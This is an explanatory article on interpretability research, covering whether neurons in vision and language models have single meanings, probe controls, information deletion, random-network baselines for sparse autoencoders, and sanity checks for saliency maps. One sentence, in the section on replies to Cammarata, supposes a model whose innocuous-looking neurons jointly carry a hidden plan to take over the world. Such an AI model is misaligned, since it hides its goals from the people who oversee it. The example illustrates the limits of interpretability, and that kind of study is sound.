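The neuron fires for the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, according to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* also lists V-shaped flames and the faces of foxes, and reports that rounded shapes move the activation in the opposite direction. If the neuron meant "cat or car", it would not fire for pool tables, trains, flames or foxes, so these results count strongly against that reading.

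Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron does not fire for a snail's shell or a Dobermann's face. The shell can't separate the three labels, because the neuron should stay silent for it under all of them. The Dobermann is at least evidence against a fourth label, "animal faces and cars". Testing whether the V is necessary would require photographs of cats and cars in which no V is visible. Separating the last two labels would require comparing how strongly the neuron fires for a plain V and for a cat's face with the same outline.

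Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October. According to HeadTopics, the new version clarifies that 4e:55 still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is the feature they share. That wording fits either of the last two columns. The claim is also more modest, since a neuron could respond to a shared shape and still carry some extra information about cats.

### Branching into related cases

Some neurons that look mixed respond to a single shape. Cammarata thinks most of the others come from what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts with one job and develops others from it during training. One language neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A researcher who saw only the finished neuron would find two triggers that look unrelated.

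Sometimes the examples that activate a unit have a link that the observer can't see. In a passage that thezvi quotes, Cammarata describes a neuron that fired mostly on "pr", but also on apparently random characters in web addresses and on some Bengali. When he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, both contained "pr" words. Another neuron responded to the *Titanic* and seemed to have several unrelated functions as well. Often it was detecting that "boat" would be the next word, which the labelling tool missed because it used only the preceding text. A comment on *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of a unit that tracks the entropy of a physical system. A researcher who had not studied thermodynamics might see no pattern in the examples that activate it.

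The risk is that someone who looks hard enough will find a link between almost any two things. The annotators in Bolukbasi and colleagues' study of BERT found patterns for random directions as often as for neurons. One control would be to mix the top examples of two randomly chosen neurons and count how often people come up with a "single meaning" for the mixture. The claim about growth is easier to test, because it predicts an order in which triggers appear. If each new trigger appears during training next to an older one, as "diy" did next to "iy", arbitrary packing would be a poor explanation.

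Another test is to vary the network's size. If superposition causes the mixing, a smaller network should pack more unrelated concepts into each neuron. Cammarata trained improved versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly interpretable at every size. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader concepts. For example, a smaller network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger ones had several neurons for particular cars.

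Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1. After changing the architecture but not the model's size or training data, Cammarata judged 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He concludes that the original neurons were hard to interpret because of an ordinary failure of learning. The result shows that mixed neurons are avoidable in this kind of network, but it rests on his own judgement of what is easy to interpret, and he calls the essay an informal working hypothesis.

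### What the percentages count

For language models, Cammarata counts neuron poles instead of neurons. A pole is one of the two signs, positive or negative, that a neuron's activation can take. In most current language models, the activation is the product of two numbers calculated from the same input. One acts as a gate and stays close to zero on most inputs, while the other can be positive or negative, so the activation can be strongly positive on some inputs and strongly negative on others. Shone and Dunlap found that the gate of the "John" neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct opens only when the neuron's activation is negative, so only its negative pole has much effect.

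In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%. The share of whole neurons with a single job would be lower, because a neuron can have a different job at each pole. If the exceptions fell on poles independently, only about 81% of neurons would have one main job at each pole, even before excluding neurons whose two jobs are not closely related.

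Many reports compare the 90% with a figure of 1.7% from 2023. That was the share of neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model, that counted as interpretable by the most generous measure in the automated project described in the previous section. As thezvi warns, the two numbers are not directly comparable. They come from different models, and the 1.7% is a share of neurons while the 90% is a share of poles. The criteria also differ. In the 2023 project, a neuron with one clear job would fail if GPT-4 described it badly, whereas the audit tests whether a pole's activations have one main job.

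Hindustan Times reports a fairer comparison, in which Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools and judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have just one main meaning. The model is the same as in 2023, so the rise from 1.7% to 70% comes entirely from better tools and a different criterion, in unknown proportions. With 500 neurons, the sampling error is about four percentage points either way, which is small compared with the uncertainty about what counts as one meaning.

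Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on how weak an activation can be and still count. A neuron for Donald Trump responds more weakly to MAGA hats and people related to him, and the *Titanic* neuron responds more weakly to other voyages and steam engines. When he looked only at strong activations in the sets he examined more closely, about 97% of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures, though the samples were small. He prefers to treat any single score as a rough guide, and says he included one because early reviewers felt lost without it.

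### Replies and later tests

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK. He thinks that the essay's criterion for a single meaning is too loose and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. His objection is reasonable where the judgment that a unit has one meaning depends on calling offshoots "related". "DIY" and "do it yourself" are clearly related, but a chain of such links can connect very different meanings, and the essay has no fixed point at which one meaning becomes two.

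Nanda also doubts that explaining single neurons can guarantee a complete picture. Hindustan Times illustrates the worry with a neuron for pointed objects that, combined with one for socks, turns out to be part of a plan to take over the world. Knowing what each neuron responds to would not reveal the plan.

A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), followed on 10 November. The researchers partly avoid the argument about what counts as one concept by grouping a neuron's activations according to what they do. They trace which earlier neurons drive the neuron and which later ones use its output, and call each group of activations with similar roles a mode. Most of the neurons they studied in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a newer model in the same family, have a single mode or one that matters far more than the rest, but some are "genuinely polysemantic".

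They also found that the model depends mostly on its strongest activations. For each input, they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the parts of the model under study, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. In ResNet-50, by contrast, Oikarinen and Weng found that much of a channel's effect came from images that activated it less strongly. Both results can be right, because the networks and tests differ, but it is unsafe to assume that a label for a neuron's strong activations covers most of what the neuron does in every network.

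The critique *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) pointed out that these sparsity figures came from a single model and tested 23 others. It counted how many neurons each model had to keep to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number kept rose about twentyfold. Larger models may therefore have narrower neurons, as Cammarata says, but a researcher would still have many more of them to read for each word.

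Arora and colleagues (2026) found that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features. This weakens one practical argument for replacing neurons with SAE features, that they let researchers describe what a model is doing with fewer units. The finding doesn't settle whether a neuron has one meaning. In the example with five concepts, two neurons are enough to represent any of them, but both are polysemantic.

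The most direct evidence about labels comes from three tests in which Tigges and colleagues gave AI models a written description of a neuron:

- A judge model used the description to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text, and was right 95% of the time.
- Activations simulated from the description replaced the real ones where the neuron fires strongly. This undid 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, measured against the most that any such repair could undo.
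- Text written to fit the description made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

The first test is fairly easy, because random text seldom comes close to the subject. The label "American states" would probably pass for a Colorado neuron. Writing new text to fit the label is a better test, since the neuron might not activate, but a pass confirms only that the label names something that activates the neuron. Tigges and colleagues describe a Colorado neuron with a rare second mode for tornadoes. Someone who knew only about Colorado could write any number of activating texts without discovering the tornado mode. To find it, a researcher has to try text that should not activate the neuron if the label is right, including text that should activate it if a rival label is right.

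The count of meanings also depends on whether a researcher looks at a neuron's inputs or its output. The "John" neuron responds to both the password tool and the Gospel author, so it looks polysemantic by its inputs but not by its output. Shone and Dunlap judged neurons by what they add, and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

Superposition could still occur elsewhere in a language model. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects it not in the neurons but in the running total that the layers share, where the need for compression is much greater. Superposition everywhere would create too much interference, like the false apple in the example above. If that is right, researchers could interpret many neurons directly but would still need a method for separating the concepts mixed in the running total.

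## Decoding evidence: probes, learned features and untrained networks

Researchers have two main methods for finding concepts that share a layer's neurons. A probe learns to predict a label, such as "noun", from the activations. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels and learns a set of directions from which it can rebuild the activations. Both can detect information that no single neuron shows. But both are trained separately from the network, so a success may be due as much to the method or the input text as to anything the network does.

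### Training a linear probe

A probing experiment involves two trained models, as Belinkov (2022) sets out in *Probing Classifiers*. The first is the network under study, whose weights stay fixed. The second is the probe, which takes the network's activations as its input. To probe for parts of speech, a researcher runs sentences through the network, records the list of activations h at one layer for each word, and pairs it with the word's correct tag. A linear probe gives every possible tag k a score and converts the scores into probabilities:

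score_k = a_k · h + b_k

P(tag k) = exp(score_k) / Σⱼ exp(score_j)

Here a_k holds one weight for each activation and b_k is a constant. Training adjusts the weights and constants until the correct tags get high probabilities. The researcher then measures accuracy on sentences not used in training. With only two labels, the probe is equivalent to one direction and a threshold, so it identifies a unit. Its accuracy measures how well that unit separates the labels.

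A probe's accuracy means little without a baseline, such as the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) trained linear probes on BERT's activations. Its probe for named entities, such as people and places, was 93.5% accurate, against a baseline of 86.1%. Its probe for the beginnings of phrases was 85.1% accurate, against a baseline of 59.3%. The phrase probe was less accurate, but it avoided 63% of its baseline's errors, compared with 53% for the named-entity probe.

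### How much the probe learns by itself

Even a large gain over the baseline may be weak evidence about the network. If the activations preserve each word's identity, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any labelling of the words, including a meaningless one.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, made this worry measurable. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag that stayed the same in every sentence, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. A probe can do well on this control task only by memorising each word's tag. They then trained the same kinds of probe on the real tags and on the random ones, using the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model.

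| Probe | Accuracy on real tags | Accuracy on random tags | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags. But the large one does nearly as well on nonsense tags, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real ones is poor evidence that ELMo has organised words by part of speech. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's two accuracies its "selectivity", which is not the same as a unit's selectivity for an event. The most popular way to restrain a probe is dropout, which randomly switches off some of its inputs during training, but this did little to raise the difference for probes with hidden layers.

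Trained and untrained layers also differed much more when compared using the control task than on accuracy alone. Hewitt and Liang took ELMo's representations of single words and passed them through layers with random weights instead of the trained layers that combine each word with its context. A linear probe on the result got 96.3% of the real tags right, against 96.6% for ELMo's second trained layer. Accuracy on the real tags exceeded accuracy on the control task by 20.6 points for the untrained layers and 31.4 for the trained one. Individual words were harder to identify from the trained layer, but the probe could still predict their parts of speech, presumably by using something the layer had learned.

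*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises this measure, objecting that the best model for a control task is a pure memoriser, so the task does not resemble the linguistic one it should be a control for. For example, the control task always gives "love" the same tag, although in real English the word is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.5% on random tags, which made it look the least selective of those compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on a control task comes from the probe alone. If a layer makes word identity easy to read, even a weak probe will do well on random tags.

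A control also has to match the shortcut a probe might take, which may be something other than word identity. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether copying an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning into another run would succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The control shuffled the success labels among states at the same position, which kept position as informative as before but removed any other link between states and labels. The paper scored probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). All 50 probes in the main analysis beat their controls, by an average AUROC margin of 0.28 for the language model LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5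 7B.

### Decodable without being used

Even if a probe passes these controls and the information is in the activations, the network may not use it. In the two-unit network from the first section, a probe that reads only u2 detects X perfectly, but u2 has no effect on the output.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this by training networks on data in which the probed property could not help with the task. The task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In all 69,652 sentence pairs of the training set, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help a network choose the right answer. For comparison, they trained the same kinds of network on equally many pairs of mixed tense. They then froze all the networks and probed them for tense on new sentences,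 half in the past tense and half in the present.

For one type of network, the probe was right 82.9% of the time after mixed-tense training and 82.8% after past-tense training. The researchers repeated the experiment with training sets in which every subject, or every object, was singular. Across three properties and four types of network, the probe's accuracy fell by at most 2.6 percentage points when the network had no use for the property during training, and in two of the twelve comparisons it rose slightly.

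Much of the tense information came from the word embeddings the networks started with, rather than from the task. These embeddings are lists of numbers for each word, produced by earlier training on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random embeddings instead, the tense probe's accuracy for the same type of network fell from 82.5% to 61.4% on the full, uncontrolled training set. Guessing would get 50%, so most of the original accuracy above that level did not come from learning about inference. But even with random embeddings, mixed-tense and past-tense training gave similar results, 63.8% and 63.1%, both better than guessing.

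An artificial task ruled out the possibility that the network needed the property. Given two strings made of the letters a and b, the network had to determine whether both began with the same letter. The researchers inserted a c at a random place in half of the strings. The c was irrelevant to the task, yet a probe could tell from the network's activations whether a string contained one, with accuracy well above chance. Networks with fewer neurons carried less of this information. Spare capacity may therefore be one reason that networks keep information they don't need, and large language models have a lot of spare capacity.

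Ravichander and colleagues conclude that a failed probe can be more informative than a successful one, but this holds only if the probe could have detected the information in the form the network stores it.

### Removing the information

Elazar and colleagues took the next step and deleted what the probe had found. If a probe reads a property along a direction w of length 1, the deletion replaces the activations h with

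h′ = h − (w · h) w

After this, every word's value along w is zero. Other directions may still carry the property, so the method trains a new probe on what remains, deletes its directions, and repeats until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common label. The researchers did this at BERT's last layer and measured how often the model still predicted the right word. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. Before any deletion, the model predicted the right word about 94% of the time.

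| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Word accuracy afterwards | After deleting random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Phrase beginning | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Phrase end | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

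In the last two rows, probes found phrase boundaries easily, but deleting that information did no harm. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from deletion, though six cases are too few to show that the two are unrelated.

"Unused" here applies only to this layer and this task. BERT's input included the word it had to predict, so the task was close to copying. When the researchers hid the word, accuracy was 57.7% before any deletion. Deleting phrase ends lowered it to 56.2%, compared with 57.3% for random directions. Deletion had a larger effect in some of the middle layers. The method also leaves some information behind, because it removes only what a linear probe can read. After the researchers deleted coarse parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers recovered most of their usual accuracy.

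The top rows have a different problem. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, so deleting 738 directions leaves the model little to work with. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment and needed 765 projections to remove fine-grained parts of speech. Word accuracy fell to 14.6%, but 765 random projections lowered it to 4.9%. Because the random control did more damage, the result is no evidence that the model uses parts of speech.

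Dobrzeniecka and colleagues then tried two methods that remove less from the activations. The simpler one, mean projection, deletes one direction per tag, the difference between the average activation for words with that tag and the average for all other words. Removing these 45 directions lowered word accuracy from 94.1% to 65.4%, while removing 45 random directions lowered it only to 93.9%. The second method, LEACE, which provably removes all linear information about the property, lowered accuracy to 71.0%. So the original conclusion about parts of speech still holds, with better evidence, but the effect shrinks from 82 percentage points to between 23 and 29. The researchers could not retest the phrase boundaries because the data were unavailable.

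### A dead salmon and a random BERT

Another way to check a decoding result is to run the same analysis on a system that cannot have the mechanism. In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge what the people were feeling. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recounts that the standard analyses of the time found places in the salmon's brain whose signal predicted the emotional situations.

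The paper repeats the demonstration on BERT, a neural network, with random weights, so the network had learned nothing. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and, at each layer, averaged the activations over the words of each sentence. They then computed principal components, the directions along which these averages vary most. Several components correlated "significantly" with whether the review was positive. A probe trained on the same activations also predicted the sentiment better than chance.

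The salmon and the correlations have the same explanation. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if no real relationship exists. By convention, researchers call a result significant when p is below 0.05, so a test of a non-existent relationship has a 5% chance of passing. Now suppose that someone tests 50 components in each of 12 layers, 600 tests in all, and that none of them has anything to do with sentiment. The expected number of false positives is

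600 × 0.05 = 30

If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰⁰, which is within one part in a trillion of certainty. The tests usually aren't independent, because each layer computes its values from the layer before. The expected number of false positives is still 30, but they tend to cluster, and a run of them across neighbouring layers can look like a mechanism that develops through the network.

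The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 600 tests, each p-value must be below 0.05/600, or about 0.00008, which keeps the chance of even one false positive at most 5%. This also makes the tests less sensitive. With 300 sentences, a correlation must reach about 0.23 to pass, instead of about 0.11, so the tests will miss real but weak relationships. A researcher who searches a large model for a neuron that tracks some event runs many more tests than this, even without computing p-values.

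*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* deliberately omits the correction and states that its correlations probably would not survive it. The probe's result is harder to dismiss, because random weights still turn the same word into similar numbers each time, so a sentence with "terrible" in it gets a different average from one without. The probe can then learn from its labelled examples which words tend to occur in negative reviews. The activations do contain the information, but it comes from the text, and the learning happens in the probe.

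The paper therefore proposes a different baseline from guessing. A researcher applies the same method to B copies of the network with random weights and counts how many score at least as high as the trained network:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 random networks match the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. The researchers tried the test on three probing tasks with 100 random networks each.

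For film reviews, now with 1,000 sentences, every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were. In the third task, a probe on the small language model Pythia-160m estimated the latitude and longitude of places from their names. This test kept the trained word embeddings and randomised only the layers above them. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location, and the probe could still recover about 38% after the random layers. The trained layers did slightly better than the embeddings, and by the end of the network the gap between trained and random layers was far larger than chance would produce. The trained layers therefore add some geographic information, but most of what the probe finds is already in the word embeddings.

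The number of random networks limits how low p can go. With 100 of them, p can't be lower than 1/101, or about 0.0099. Testing 12 layers with a Bonferroni correction requires p to be about 0.0042 or lower, which takes at least 239 random networks.

### Features from untrained language models

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) might seem safer, because they have no labels to memorise. An SAE first computes a list of feature activations z from a layer's activations h, and then uses them to rebuild h as a weighted sum of directions from its dictionary:

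z = ReLU(W h + b)

ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + ... + z_m d_m + c

Training chooses the weights W, the directions d and the constants b and c to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ (z₁ + z₂ + ... + z_m)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty for using many features at once, and λ sets its strength. The directions usually have length 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the activations smaller. For example, suppose h = (0.8, 0.6). The SAE could rebuild it from the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) with activations of 0.8 and 0.6, which total 1.4. If the dictionary also contains the direction (0.8, 0.6), the SAE could rebuild h from that one feature with an activation of 1. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the second has a smaller penalty, so an SAE tends to give a separate direction to any combination that occurs often. A popular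 variant has no penalty and keeps only the k largest activations.

The training objective of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not include the network's output. Reconstructing a part of the activations that later layers ignore therefore lowers the training loss as much as reconstructing a part they depend on. After training, researchers have a language model describe each feature and score the description, as they do for neurons.

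Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, asked whether those scores would fall if the network had learned nothing. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. The SAEs had 64 times as many features as the layer had dimensions and kept the 32 largest activations. They compared each trained model with several versions that had random weights. They also included a trained model that received fresh random noise in place of each word, to show what failure should look like.

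To score a description, they marked words in a set of excerpts and had a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, judge from the description which of the marked words really activated the feature. They did this for 100 features from each SAE. In the 6.9-billion-weight model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while those for the noise inputs were close to chance. Trained and random networks also did not differ clearly in how well the SAEs rebuilt their activations. In the smallest models, though, random networks scored lower.

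Descriptions of features in a random network can be correct. If a feature activates only on one word, a description that names the word is accurate and easy to apply, so it scores highly. But the high score doesn't show that training built the feature. Heap and colleagues suggest that language already has a sparse structure, in which any one word or topic is usually absent, and that random layers preserve or even strengthen this structure. Their small-scale simulations gave some support to both possibilities.

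A different measurement did separate the networks. For each feature, the researchers calculated how widely its activation was spread over different tokens in its top excerpts, using the entropy

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is token i's share of the feature's total activation. A feature that activates on a single token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that activates equally on eight tokens has 3 bits. In trained networks, the entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later features responded to topics or meanings instead of particular words. In random networks it stayed low. High entropy isn't enough by itself, since the features from noise inputs had it too. But a feature that responds to many different words and still has an accurate description is better evidence of learning than a high description score alone.

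Heap and colleagues also cite studies that found clearer differences between trained and random networks. In work on chess, SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from the trained networks, and in work on a one-layer language model, description scores differed between the two. Results therefore vary between models, and researchers can't know whether the problem affects their own until they have run the random-network control. Saliency maps and some causal methods have also produced plausible explanations of random networks.

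### What a control network leaves open

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sorts such failures into four kinds, and a control network helps with some more than others. One kind is estimation error, which ordinary statistics can deal with. It includes the 30 false positives and results that change when someone reruns the analysis with another dataset or random seed.

Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly. Suppose a network represents X by switching on exactly one of two neurons, and all four combinations of on and off are equally common. No linear probe can be right more than 75% of the time, although a probe with a hidden layer could be perfect. Comparing the network with random networks would not reveal this problem. A more flexible probe might, but it would bring back the memorisation that Hewitt and Liang measured.

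The other two kinds are non-identifiability, as with u1 and u2, and a mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim. Random networks help with this mismatch when the claim is about learning, because they show how much a probe can decode from an untrained network. They don't help when the claim is that the network uses what the probe decodes. If the weights of the two-unit network were randomised, u2 would probably track X less well, so the trained u2 would pass the test even though the network doesn't use it.

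A unit can also fail the test and still matter a great deal. Random layers often let information from the input pass through, so a probe may do as well on them as on trained layers that rely on the same information. This seems to happen with parts of speech in BERT. In the tests with random networks, only the middle layers beat the control, yet Dobrzeniecka and colleagues damaged word prediction by deleting part-of-speech information from the last layer. The two studies used different data, but their results are compatible, because comparison with a random network measures what the trained layers add to the information, while deletion tests whether the output depends on it.

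The choice of control depends on the claim. A random rotation of a layer's activations, one of the alternatives the paper lists that take little compute, would be nearly useless as a control for a linear probe, because the probe can rotate its own weights to match. It would be a good control for the claim that individual neurons are special, because it replaces them with arbitrary directions, like those in Bolukbasi and colleagues' study. If the claim is that a network represents tense because its task requires it, a network with random weights is too weak a control, since training can leave tense in the activations for other reasons. The better control is a network trained on a version of the same task in which tense is no longer useful, as Ravichander and colleagues did.

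## Gradient evidence: saliency maps

Deleting information from a layer tests whether the output depends on it, but the deletion may also damage other things. A gradient measures dependence without changing anything. In the two-unit network, where the output equals u1, the gradient of the output is 1 with respect to u1 and 0 with respect to u2, so gradients distinguish the two units, while recording their activations cannot.

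Most gradient methods score each pixel or word of the input instead of scoring a unit. A picture of all the scores is a saliency map. Each method measures something narrower than what the network "looked at", though people often read the maps as a record of that.

### Six ways to score an input

Let S(x) be a network's score for one class, such as "dog", on an image x whose pixel values are x₁, x₂ and so on. The plain **gradient** gives pixel i the score

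∂S(x)/∂xᵢ

A saliency map is based on how fast a network's score for a class, such as "dog", would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. A single backward pass computes this slope for every pixel by starting at the output and multiplying slopes layer by layer. Many maps show only the size of the slope, not whether brightening the pixel would raise or lower the score. The maps also tend to be speckled, and a variant called SmoothGrad reduces the speckle by averaging maps over noisy copies of the image.

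**Gradient times input** multiplies the slope by the pixel's value:

xᵢ · ∂S(x)/∂xᵢ

This estimates how much higher or lower the score is because the pixel has its current value instead of zero. The estimate is exact if the slope is constant between zero and that value, as in a linear model.

**Integrated gradients** drops that assumption. The researcher picks a baseline image x′, often a black one, moves from it to the real image in a straight line, and averages the slope along the way:

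IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image. In practice, the integral is computed as a sum over 20 to 300 steps, according to the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026). By the chain rule, the pixels' scores add up to S(x) − S(x′), so the method divides the difference between the image's score and the baseline's among the pixels.

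**Grad-CAM** works with the channels of the last convolutional layer. If A_k(i, j) is the activation of channel k at position (i, j), and Z is the number of positions, then

w_k = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂A_k(i, j)

map(i, j) = ReLU(Σₖ w_k A_k(i, j))

A channel gets a large weight if raising its activations would raise the class score. The map shows where in the picture the channels that favour the class are active. It is coarse because the last layer has few positions.

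Ordinary backpropagation passes a gradient back through a ReLU whenever the ReLU was active. **Guided backpropagation** also requires the incoming gradient to be positive, and otherwise passes back zero. Its maps are cleaner, but it is hard to say what they measure. Take a network that computes h = ReLU(1 − x) and outputs 1 − h. At x = 0.5, raising x lowers h, which raises the output, so the true slope is 1. But the gradient reaching the ReLU is −1, so guided backpropagation replaces it with zero and gives x a score of 0.

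**Occlusion** needs no gradient. It covers a patch p and runs the network again:

S(x) − S(x with patch p replaced)

Occlusion measures how far the score falls when, say, a grey square covers part of the picture. This is a real intervention on the input, but it requires running the network once for each patch, and the training data may not have included grey squares.

### Saturation and the choice of baseline

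The same small network shows how the methods can disagree. Its output is f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. At x = 2, the gradient and gradient times input are therefore both 0, even though changing x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. This is called saturation.

Integrated gradients from a baseline of 0 passes through the points 2α. The slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half, so

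IG = (2 − 0) · (½ · 1 + ½ · 0) = 1

That is the full change in the output. Occlusion, with 0 as the replacement, also gives f(2) − f(0) = 1. Both 0 and 1 are correct, because a small change to x at this point would not affect the output, while replacing x with 0 would lower it by 1.

But the attribution of 1 depends on the baseline. With a single input, integrated gradients always equals f(x) − f(x′), where x′ is the baseline, so a baseline of 0.5 gives 0.5 and any baseline of 1 or more gives 0.

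With several inputs, the baseline also determines how credit is divided among them. Sarpong and Commey use the example f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1). From a baseline of (0, 0), each input's slope at step α is α, so each gets ½. From a baseline of (1, 0), only x₂ changes along the path, so x₂ gets 1 and x₁ gets 0. Occlusion, which here replaces one input at a time with zero, gives each input a score of 1, so the two scores add up to twice the output.

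With a black baseline, any black pixel in an image has xᵢ − x′ᵢ = 0 and scores zero, however much the network relies on it. A map for a black cat in snow would leave the cat's fur blank. Sarpong and Commey also cite work showing that switching from a zero baseline to an average-image baseline can change the sign of most features' scores for the same model and input.

### Randomised weights and randomised labels

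If saliency methods disagree, researchers need a way to test which maps reflect the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, both similar to the random-network controls for probes. The first replaces the network's trained weights with random ones and checks whether the map changes. The second does the same check after retraining the network on data with shuffled labels. A network trained this way can memorise its training set but doesn't learn what digits or dogs look like, so a map that explains learned knowledge should change here too.

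In the main version of the weight test, the researchers randomised the weights of Inception v3, an image classifier, in 17 stages from the output layer down to the input. They also tested smaller networks on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. For the label test, they trained the smaller networks to over 95% accuracy on the shuffled training labels, but the networks' accuracy on new images stayed at chance.

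| Method | Map after randomising the weights | Map after training on shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | changes | changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | changes | changes, with more disconnected patches |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | signs scrambled, object still visible | signs change, object still visible |
| Guided backpropagation | stays the same | changes, but still covers most of the digit |

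For the method in the third row, the rank correlation between the original and randomised maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, provided signs were included. When signs were ignored, the correlation stayed high, and the outline of a bird remained visible after several stages of randomisation. This happens because the method multiplies the slopes by the input. If a picture has a black background of zeros, multiplying it by random numbers leaves the background at zero and the object standing out. Someone judging by eye could mistake the map for an explanation, even though its slopes are noise.

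Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a neural network. This output looked strikingly like some saliency maps, especially those from guided backpropagation. The researchers attributed part of the resemblance to architecture. In a network with one convolutional layer, the slope at a pixel depends only on which nearby ReLUs are on. That pattern, and therefore the slope, is the same across a patch of plain sky but changes at an edge, so the edge appears in the map whether or not the network has been trained.

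One response was to repair the methods. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (Gupta and Arora, 2019) computes gradient times input for every label and keeps a pixel only if the chosen label has the most extreme score for it, either the highest positive or the lowest negative. In a randomised network, every label is equally likely to have the most extreme score. With 1,000 labels, chance would leave only one or two pixels in every thousand, and the map does go almost blank. The method also removes features, such as edges, that have similarly high scores for every label. Passing the sanity checks guarantees little, however, because a method can produce a blank map when the weights are random and still produce a wrong one for a trained network.

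### Tasks where the right map is known

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the weight test does not separate the properties of the method from those of the task. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so the correct map for a trained network highlights the digit. The map for a random network that merely preserves its input may highlight it too, in which case the two maps would match even if the method were perfect. In causal terms, the task is a common cause of what the trained network learns and which images the researchers test it on.

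They therefore designed tasks in which the correct map should not resemble the picture as a whole:

- One network learned to tell whether the bottom half of a digit was missing.
- Two networks saw digits to which the researchers had sometimes added a rectangle or a circle. One had to name the digit and the other the modification.
- Another network saw two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and had to name the object from the first of two groups, here the espresso.

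On all three, guided backpropagation, like the plain gradient, gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks. For the pair of photographs, both methods highlighted only the espresso with the trained network but both objects with the random one.

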